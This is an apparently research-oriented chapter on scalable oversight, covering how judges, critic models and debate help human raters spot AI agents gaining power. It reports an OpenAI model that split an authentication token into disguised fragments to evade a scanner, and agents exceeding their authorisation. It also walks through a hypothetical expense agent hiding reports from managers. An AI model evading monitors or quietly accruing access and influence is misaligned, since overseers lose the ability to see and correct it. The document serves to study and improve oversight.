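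### Real gains that nobody flagged

Recall is much less certain than precision in *SysAdmin*. The annotators began with 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had not flagged and agreed with the judge on all of them. They then read more, without reporting how many, and still found no misses. The researchers therefore assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless, which makes recall 100 percent. They list this assumption among the study's limitations.

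Even if annotators find no gains in a random sample of unflagged tasks, the judge may have missed some. If a share $m$ of the unflagged tasks contains a gain, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tasks contain none is $(1-m)^n$. That chance drops to 5 percent when $m$ is about $3/n$, so a clean sample can rule out only miss rates above roughly that level. If the annotators had read 300 unflagged tasks and found no gains, a miss rate of 1 percent would still be possible. One percent of 2,749 is about 27 missed cases, and with the 40 that the judge found, recall could be as low as 40/67, or 60 percent. The initial sample of 51, taken alone, allows a miss rate of nearly 6 percent, which would mean more than 150 missed cases and recall of about 20 percent.

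These are the worst cases consistent with the samples, and the true number of misses could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the annotators recognise every gain they read about, but they won't if they tend to overlook the same kinds of gain as the judge. And it treats the tasks as independent, although every run used the same ten tasks in the same order.

To be 95 percent confident that the judge had missed fewer than five cases, annotators would have to read about 1,240 of the 2,749 unflagged tasks. They could save time by reading more of the tasks that the judge scored just below its threshold, as long as they adjust for this when they estimate the total. But they should keep part of the sample purely random, because a gain that the judge doesn't detect at all will have a score of zero.

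The assumed recall also affects the headline result. *SysAdmin* estimates the true rate of power-seeking as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of tasks flagged, $q_0$ the share of harmless tasks that the judge leaves alone, and $q_1$ its recall. With $q_1=1$ the estimate is 1.4 percent. With $q_1=0.6$ it is 2.4 percent.

When a model flags nothing, $\hat p=0$ and the formula gives an estimate of zero or below, whatever the recall. The developer then can't estimate the true rate until people read some of the records. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

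Comparing a monitor's flags with staff complaints is a weak substitute for the random sample. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that might have escaped notice. This is encouraging, but the comparison measures recall only on incidents that somebody noticed.

### A judge that finds too much harm

Like *SysAdmin*'s judge, the judge in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) finds more wrong than people do. *Blind Refusal* asked models to help users get around rules, most of them unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A GPT-5.4 judge recorded whether the model helped, and whether a refusal cited some harm apart from the rule-breaking itself, such as physical danger. Two reviewers then checked 200 of its classifications.

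The judge agreed with the reviewers almost perfectly on how the model had responded (by helping, deflecting or flatly refusing), with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. The kappas for harm were only 0.56 and 0.50, and the judge consistently found harm more often than the reviewers did. It flagged harm in about 70 percent of the replies that didn't help, which Pattison and colleagues think is probably too many. It is fairly easy to tell from the text whether a reply contains usable advice, but deciding whether it cites a separate harm takes interpretation, as does deciding whether an agent has gained power.

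The judge's negative answers were much more reliable. Whenever it found no separate harm, the reviewers' consensus was that there was none. This suggests that raters should spend most of their time on the flags. But the same statistic can make a judge look better than it is when real cases are rare. By the annotators' count, a judge that never flagged anything in *SysAdmin* would have been right on 98.6 percent of the tasks and missed all 40 confirmed cases.

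### Gains that no single step shows

Flagging one step at a time works when a single step contains the excess. It would probably catch the expense agent's finance account but miss the influence of the approval summaries, since each summary is ordinary. A gain can also come from something the agent fails to do. If it borrows administrator rights for a repair and never gives them back, there is no step to mark. Twenty requests for a little more computing time may each look modest even though the total is far more than the job needs.

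An agent can also split up an action so that no single part looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, the string of characters that grants access. The model then broke the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner.

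OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no figures for what was caught or missed. In one missed case, a model connected to other machines under its owner's account, and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. Raters looking for gains of access might consider that more serious.

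Even a monitor that reads everything needs categories that fit the faults it finds. In the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, the judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those as faults of brand voice. None of the notes stopped anything, because the automatic check did not use the judge's scores. A model that flags gains of power similarly needs categories for influence and lasting access, and its flags have to reach a rater.

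Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge how things stood before and after each turn, though they have not tested it. This seems promising for permissions. Comparing them at the start and end of a job would reveal the administrator rights that the agent never returned, even though no step mentions them. But the comparison would miss influence over managers, which isn't on any list of permissions. The developer would need another measure for that, such as how often managers opened the full reports before and after the summaries began.

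Models are better at judging a whole record than at finding the steps that matter. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records that averaged 24 steps. In the risky records, agents went wrong without any outside attack, sometimes by exceeding what the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly classified 85 percent of the records as risky or safe, against 93 percent for people. Calling every record risky would have scored 75 percent. The model found only 59 percent of the risky steps, even though a mark within three steps of the right place counted as correct. People found 89 percent, but they had trained with the annotators, and the test contained only records that all three annotators had accepted. Because a model's flag may be a few steps off, raters should read several steps on either side of it.

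Judging a sequence as it unfolds is harder than judging it afterwards. When Wang and colleagues cut the risky records off just after the first risky action, no model classified more than about 67 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 models reread the growing history after each turn and decide whether to interrupt. On average, the models interrupted before the first sign of danger in 47 percent of cases. Many of them were reacting to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, the open-weight models lost most of their ability to anticipate danger. Such models could therefore miss a risk like a finance account with no expiry date, which contains no alarming words.

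The models in *PASTABench* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a developer should still test its own flagging model on records as long as those its agents produce. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results showed no sign of this drop.

Repeated reading also takes a lot of computation. *AgentTrust* (2026) puts a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code at 100,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. If such a session has 200 steps of 500 tokens each, reading it once at the end takes 100,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far after each step takes $500\times(1+2+\dots+200)$, or about 10 million tokens, 100 times as many, though storing the model's earlier work can reduce the computation. When the aim is only to collect labels, one reading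 at the end is enough, because raters judge the record afterwards. Rereading is worth the extra computation when someone needs to stop the agent before it finishes.

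## Having a critic model explain the gain

A flag shows the rater which step to look at, but the rater still has to work out what is wrong with it. A critic model explains the problem in writing. For the expense agent's finance account, the rater might see a score of 0.8, or a flag on the step that creates the account. A critique might read, "This account will still work after the job ends, because the agent set no expiry date." Unlike the score, this gives the rater a specific claim to check by opening the account's settings and seeing whether the date is missing.

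The critic's explanation can also be wrong. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had models critique single steps by customer-service and coding agents, and three experienced data scientists checked 1,131 of the critiques. They judged 555 to be right about both the place and the reason. Another 289 found a real error but explained it badly, and 287 objected to a step that was fine. A rater who used the critiques only to locate errors would have looked in the right place about three quarters of the time, but only about half of the explanations were right. The best model was right about the place in about 88 percent of its critiques and about the reason in about 65 percent. The data scientists read only records in which some model had found an error, so these figures measure precision and not recall.

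### Critiques of summaries

Much of this research goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). In that study, raters judged short summaries that answered a question about a text, such as what a story's setting was. To train the critic, the researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate critiques that people had written of its summaries. The same model also learned to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

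The raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Raters who saw critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the summaries that the model itself had written, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7. Unaided raters found at least one flaw in 54 percent and gave an average rating of 5.6.

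Longer lists could mean that raters accepted bad critiques. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. Unaided raters found these planted flaws 27 percent of the time and aided raters 45 percent. The writers considered 73 percent of the unaided raters' critiques valid and 71 percent of the aided raters', so the help added few errors. But aided raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the extra flaws that raters found across the whole experiment were minor.

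The critic learned from the same pool of raters that it later helped. Saunders and colleagues think a model trained this way is unlikely to write a critique that none of those raters would have written. This seriously limits its ability to reveal power gains. If nobody in the pool ever objects to accounts that never expire, a critic trained to imitate them is unlikely to mention such accounts.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can put into words the flaws it can detect. The model wrote two summaries, and its own flaw detector chose between them. Separately, the model critiqued both summaries, people judged how serious each critique was, and the summary with the less serious critique was chosen. The detector method picked better summaries than the critique method, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. The detector also did better on a logic puzzle, but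 critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. Some of the gap may not come from flaws the model could have described. For example, the detector might have recognised the style of a writer whose summaries were often poor.

Later studies also find that a model can detect a fault and still fail to explain it. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), models that were good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones were not always good at grading the error. In *RPCBench* (2026), models received requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. When a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, its answer left the problem out 27 percent of the time. These models had already stated the problem in their reasoning, so asking for it directly might have been enough. If a flagging model gives an agent's record a high score but the critic can't write anything convincing about it, a rater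 should still read the record.

### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on a harder task. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to use only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

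CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Even ChatGPT, with no special training as a critic, caught more than the reviewers did. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. The competing critiques were written by people, according to the paper's abstract, or by ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's announcement.

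CriticGPT also invented more problems and raised more nitpicks than the reviewers did. When reviewers edited its critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviewers produced by themselves. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

This suggests that the reviewers mainly filtered the critic's output. They improved its precision but added little to its recall. If raters of agents' records behave the same way, they will probably miss a power gain that the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels but add new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse.

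They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases they lowered the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened only 6 percent of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because people reviewed answers with its help only where it had flagged a problem. But it shows that raters had missed many real faults, and that about three quarters of the critiques did not change the rating much.

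### What later critics added

CriticGPT read short, isolated pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search a whole repository and run programs. With this access, a model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful, although authors may have made some changes just to satisfy the reviewer.

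Access to the agent's environment should matter even more for power gains, because an agent's record seldom shows details such as how long finance accounts normally last. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic gets tools for inspecting the application the agent is working in, and is told to check the agent's work against it without changing anything. A power critic could look up account settings and approval logs in the same way. Its access should also be read-only, because the ability to change those settings would itself be a power gain.

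Another idea is to critique the critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging becomes easier at each level. One group answered exam questions, a second read two of those answers, compared them and gave their own, and a third also read two of the comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent in the first group to 83 percent in the second and 91 percent in the third.

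The last group had the benefit of everyone else's work, so the researchers also took majority votes that used about the same total effort. Across five tasks, the second level did zero to four percentage points better than a vote among first-level critiques. Each task had 64 questions, so the largest gain is two or three questions.

The results were less consistent when an AI model wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics, people alone got 44 percent right. With the larger of two models, they got 69 percent right after reading its answers, 70 percent after adding its critiques, and 66 percent after adding its critiques of those critiques. Accuracy fell at this last level in three of the four tests. In experiments without people, extra levels of critique generally helped a small model supervise larger ones, but a stronger model did better by critiquing a weaker model's answers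 directly.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* adds support for the idea that finding errors is easier than producing answers. In this 2026 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16 percent of questions correctly, but 95 percent of its verdicts on answers matched those of a much stronger model. Matching a stronger model doesn't prove the verdicts were right, however, and both studies used questions whose answers someone could check. For the expense agent, a second critic could confirm that the first had quoted the record correctly, but it would have no better basis than the first for predicting what managers will do next year.

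### A useful critique of a power gain

A critique of a power gain should contain six things:

1. The step, quoted from the record, or several steps if the gain comes from combining them.
2. The resource, access or influence gained, and who gains it.
3. Each link in the chain from the step to the gain.
4. The evidence for each link, or an admission that there is none.
5. A way to do the task that gives the agent less power.
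6. A finding that would prove the critique wrong.

Nobody has tested this form on power gains, but parts of it come from work on other tasks. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the code. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits critiques into single claims, much as this form splits a chain into links. The evidence belongs beside each claim because good writing can hide a lack of evidence. In *Diptych* (2026), a study of music production, AI help made people's judgements longer and more technical but no more accurate.

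*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a similar form for customer-service agents, in which the critic describes the mistake in one sentence and then gives the correct action. If the critic can't think of a less empowering way to do the task, the task may really require the access. But there is often another way, at least in coding. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that when a reviewing model refused an agent's action and gave a reason, the agent found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

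Here is a weak critique of the expense agent:

> The agent has inserted itself into the approval process and is building up power over the finance department. Managers may gradually lose control of company spending.

This critique could be true, but a rater can't check it because it quotes no step and doesn't explain how managers would lose control. A similar critique could be written about almost any software that a finance department installs.

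A strong critique might read like this, with invented details:

> In step 41, the agent writes, "Send managers the summary for approval. Don't attach the report." This gives the agent influence over which expenses managers question. Managers opened 46 of the last 50 reports before the change and 4 of the 50 since (approval log). Report 212 includes a hotel bill for twice the company's limit, but its summary leaves the bill out. The record doesn't show whether the manager would have refused it. The agent could meet the same deadline by attaching the full report and listing every charge over the limit. This critique is wrong if managers see such charges elsewhere before approving them, such as in an alert from the finance system.

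The strong critique makes a smaller claim. It doesn't accuse the agent of hiding the bill, and it states that one link has no evidence. A rater who disagrees can identify the exact sentence to dispute.

### Which links a rater can check

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, the source text was there for the rater to consult. McAleese and colleagues' contractors could run the code. A power critique mixes claims of that kind with claims about an organisation and about the future:

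| Claim | Can a rater check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped attaching reports | Yes, in the record |
| A summary left out a large hotel bill | Yes, by comparing the summary with the report |
| Managers now seldom open reports | Yes, with access to the approval log, but only some weeks after the change |
| Managers see such bills nowhere else | Only by asking someone in finance |
| The manager would have refused the bill | Not really; the manager could only guess afterwards |
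| Managers will still rely on summaries next year | Not yet |

The first two claims are similar to claims about a flaw in a summary, so the earlier results should apply to them fairly well. Raters will probably still disagree sometimes, since Saunders and colleagues' raters agreed only about 75 percent of the time when they compared how helpful critiques were. Raters can check the next two claims only if they have access to the logs and the people who know. Outside contractors with no access to the company would have to guess at both, even though the facts exist.

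There is little reason to expect the results to transfer to the last two claims. Saunders and colleagues note that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Their example is a question about how to solve climate change, where the checker may need to answer difficult economic questions that depend on climate predictions. A rater who has to decide whether managers will keep relying on summaries faces much the same problem.

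The lack of an answer key also makes it harder to train a power critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if it is relevant and a model that reads it then produces a correct answer. A developer could adapt this for the finance account by checking that the revised plan still gets the reports out and that the new account expires. But no such check can establish whether a manager has kept her influence. The developer could train only on gains that someone can verify, but then the critic might learn to write only about those.

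Critiques that quote a step also suit some gains better than others. Quoting one step is enough for the finance account, but not for administrator rights that an agent never returned. For those rights, a critique would have to quote the step that granted them and point to the list of permissions at the end of the job. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program, which are the closest equivalent in code to a gain that comes from combining harmless steps.

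Some conjectures can only be checked later. On the day the agent changed the approval process, a critic could only have predicted that managers would stop opening reports, because the approval log did not yet contain the evidence. The developer can save that prediction, check it against the log a month later and correct the label if necessary. Over time, these checks would also show how often the critic's predictions come true.

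### A few critiques or many

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to contain invented problems and nitpicks. They could adjust this balance with a search method that rewarded longer or shorter critiques. They did not know which balance would produce the best labels, because testing each setting would have meant collecting labels and training again.

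Trębacz and colleagues chose precision over recall for their code reviewer, on the grounds that people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They give a rule for deciding whether a comment is worth showing. If $p$ is the chance that it is correct, $S$ what a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, the expected benefit is

$$pS-V-(1-p)F.$$

This is positive when $p>(V+F)/(S+F)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching a power gain is worth 120 minutes of someone's time and a false alarm wastes 5 minutes beyond the time spent checking. If a critique quotes the step and links to the log, a rater might check it in 10 minutes, so it is worth showing if its chance of being right is above 15/125, or 12 percent. If the rater has to spend an hour asking around the finance department, the threshold is 65/125, or 52 percent. Good evidence helps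 by making a critique more likely to be right and quicker to check.

The rule is less helpful when people can't agree on $S$. Someone who fears a serious loss of control might consider catching the gain worth 10,000 minutes, which would make even the hour-long check worthwhile when a critique has a 0.65 percent chance of being right. Raters would then see about 150 wrong critiques for each right one. The rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, although a rater who has dismissed 100 critiques in a row will probably not read the next one carefully.

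Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automatic checks that run during a model's training, where nobody has to read them. Raters' labels also end up in training, but raters have to read the critiques first, so precision seems more important here. Even critiques that raters reject may affect them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can influence which problems people attend to. A rater busy with eight speculations about the finance account may not look at the summaries.

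A rule that admits only well-supported critiques will tend to remove the power gains that raters are most likely to miss on their own, because the evidence for a long-horizon gain mostly doesn't exist yet. A reasonable compromise is to show two or three well-supported critiques and at most one speculative critique, clearly marked, that names a fact someone could look up. For the finance account, that fact might be whether anybody reviews old accounts. The developer can store the remaining speculative critiques and check a random sample after a few months to estimate how many real gains the rule kept from the raters.

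## Setting two models to argue for and against the gain

A critic model gives the rater only one side of the case. If its critique of the expense agent's approval summaries is wrong, the rater has to find the mistake alone. In a debate, a second model argues for the opposite answer and is rewarded for exposing such mistakes.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training models whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. It works like this:

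1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each model states its answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly as much reward as the loser loses.

In the original debate proposal, the models choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign them opposite answers, so one model must argue for something false. After training, a developer could skip the debate and use only the models' answers, but a rater who wants help with an agent's record would read the debate.

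### Why a false claim should lose

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A model that defends a false claim has to keep it consistent with everything the judge might check, while its opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters recommending a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather, but if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, this single line of argument is evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, a beginner can see who won a game of Go without understanding the moves.

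In symbols, let $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with the first debater after question $q$, statement $x$ and reply $y$. The first debater has a winning argument if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that some statement survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternating statements and replies. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

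A dispute over a count shows where this strength comes from. Suppose the expense agent has written 1,024 summaries, and one debater claims that 30 of them left out a charge over the company's limit when the true number is 10. The judge asks that debater for a separate count for each half of the summaries. The two counts must add up to 30, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The judge then asks the debater to split that half again. After ten rounds the debaters disagree about a single summary, so the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and compare one summary with its report.

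The premise should hold only under certain conditions. The debaters must be about equally capable, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model. The debaters also need evidence that neither can fake. For example, debating how a coin landed is no use if the judge never sees the coin. The debate must end at a point simple enough for the judge to check, and the debaters must not change their story along the way.

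The only experiment in the original paper shows how much this last condition matters. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a particular false digit in advance, but only 74.4 percent if it did not.

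### A debate about the approval summaries

Suppose two models debate whether routing approvals through the agent's summaries gives the agent influence over managers. One argues that it does, because the agent decides what managers know when they approve an expense. The other argues that the summaries only save time. The first quotes the step where the agent gave instructions not to attach the full reports. The second replies that the reports are still in the finance system, where any manager can open them. The first then claims that the agent moved them to a folder that managers don't have permission to open.

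The debaters now disagree about a fact that the rater can check by trying to open the folder with a manager's permissions. If it doesn't open, managers have lost access to it, and the summaries do more than save time. If it opens, the first model has made a false claim and loses.

But an open folder wouldn't show that the agent has no influence. Managers might be able to open every report and still open only 4 in 50. The first model should have argued that managers don't read the reports, not that they can't. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, it can't switch to the better argument now, because a debater who switches arguments loses. Perfect debaters would have chosen the stronger argument at the start, but real ones may not, so a rater should record only the specific fact that the debate settled and not treat the winner's answer to the wider question as proven.

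### Experiments with human judges

The first tests of debate with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each text to choose between the answers. Short extracts from the text made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

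Parrish's group next tried counter-arguments, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time the judges had up to five minutes per decision and could abstain. With extracts alone, they were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. With arguments and counter-arguments added, they were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer.

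Later experiments hid the story from the judges, who had to rely on what the debaters quoted. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Software marked genuine quotations, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

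*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with models as debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the most persuasive. The GPT-4 Turbo figures below come from this paper, and the others from Michael and colleagues.

| Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
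|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate, though still better than with no help where the researchers measured that. The exception was GPT-4, which probably argued for wrong answers too poorly for the comparison to mean much. Human judges rejected its wrong answers more often than they accepted its right ones. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the mistakes that judges made with a human adviser, they had failed to draw out the key evidence, and there was no opponent to quote it.

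The comparison by Michael and colleagues has some weaknesses. They introduced the single adviser only partway through data collection, and the same 19 people served as debaters and judges. They also found that mistaken verdicts often had avoidable causes. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in a third, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or straight after changing sides.

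Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, with other models acting as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. Persuasiveness seems to do less harm when an equally persuasive model can argue the other side.

A rater with a critic model is close to the single-adviser case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A critic told to argue as strongly as it can that a step gains power will do so even when the step is harmless. The experiments' advisers were wrong half the time, but real critics needn't be. A critic that usually stays silent about harmless steps would mislead raters less than those advisers did.

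The experiments also suggest that the evidence debaters quote may help more than their arguments. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, extracts helped but arguments didn't. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from their debates, model judges became less accurate. When they kept only the quotations, the judges were more accurate than with both quotations and arguments. A rater of the approval summaries should therefore probably see the approval log and the folder's permissions before reading either model's arguments about them.

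### Model judges and stronger debaters

When judges couldn't see the story, debaters could help by revealing what it said. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. All the judges were models. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine tasks, which included mathematics, coding and logic. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

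How much a debater can reveal to someone rating an agent's record depends partly on the record's length. A debater can add little when the rater is judging one short step with all the logs open. If the record runs to several hundred steps, the rater may have access to all of it and still never find the step that matters, which makes the task more like judging a debate about a story the rater can't read.

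Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is more realistic than assigning half of them a false one. A single adviser convinced judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected slightly more of the right ones. Without an opponent, an adviser's mistakes could therefore pass into raters' labels.

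Debate may weaken as the models being judged get stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied games in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, on an Elo scale like the one for chess players, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 percent in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates fell further when the overseen system was even stronger. These are rates of success against a stronger opponent, so they aren't comparable with the accuracy figures for human judges. Even so, a method that fails almost half the time would not be enough by itself to catch serious gains of power.

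Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried a format closer to ordinary critique in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judges, again all models, could see the problem and the solution. In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points, and the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for right and wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

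Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. One of those judges checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when it had one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and human raters may behave differently, but a developer could test both conditions on its own raters.

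### When the deciding claim is a forecast

Unlike the dispute over the folder, a dispute over whether managers will still rely on the summaries next year doesn't end in something the rater can check. One debater might predict that the company will drop the full reports and that staff who remember them will leave. The other might predict that an auditor will complain in March and managers will go back to reading everything. Every event in both stories is plausible, and neither debater can prove its case.

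Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulations that involve chance. If a process always runs the same way, debaters can keep halving it until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step. When chance is involved, a dishonest debater can choose a series of events that looks plausible at each step but is extremely unlikely overall. An honest opponent might show that the question is still open by telling an equally plausible story with a different ending. But a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast, and Irving and colleagues don't offer a general solution.

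When no fact can settle the matter, the rater rewards the model whose story is easier to believe. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already think. If raters assume that old accounts are harmless, models will learn that predicting trouble from those accounts loses the debate.

A partial solution is to let a debater answer that nobody can settle the question yet, and reward it for showing why. Its opponent could win by pointing to evidence that settles it. Irving and colleagues warn that the judge has to strike a balance, because debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins.

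Another option is to debate the present facts that the forecast depends on, such as whether managers can switch the summaries off, whether anyone still knows the old procedure, and whether the company has set a date to review the arrangement. Each of these facts helps to show how hard the agent's influence would be to undo, though none establishes what will happen next year.

A developer that saves predictions to check later could also ask for a probability with each one and score it. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by $\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability a judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. If debaters' forecasts were scored the same way but without the penalty, a prediction of 90 percent would score about −0.15 if it came true and −3.3 if it didn't, which would discourage confident guesses. For gains that take years to appear, though,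 the score would arrive too late to train the model that made the forecast.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Even when a question has a definite answer, an honest debater may be unable to show where a false argument goes wrong. The dishonest debater makes a long and complicated argument, and the honest one has no short reply. Barnes and Christiano identified this problem in 2020 and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

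*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides its possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The opponent may know that this is false, because some tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win an ordinary debate, the opponent has to name the range that contains a factor, and if the number is large enough, neither debater can find it.

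Something similar could happen with power. A model might defend an agent's new role in a finance department with 20 claims about permissions, staff and procedures. Its opponent may have good reason to think the agent ends up with more influence than it needs, but be unable to say which claim is false. A rater who expects the opponent to point to the mistake would side with the defender.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to name the false claim. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Suppose exactly one of the 20 claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 95 percent chance of being true. Each estimate looks reasonable, so the prover has trouble challenging any of them. But a 5 percent chance of being false for each of 20 claims adds up to one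 expected false claim, which is a reason to reject the whole argument.

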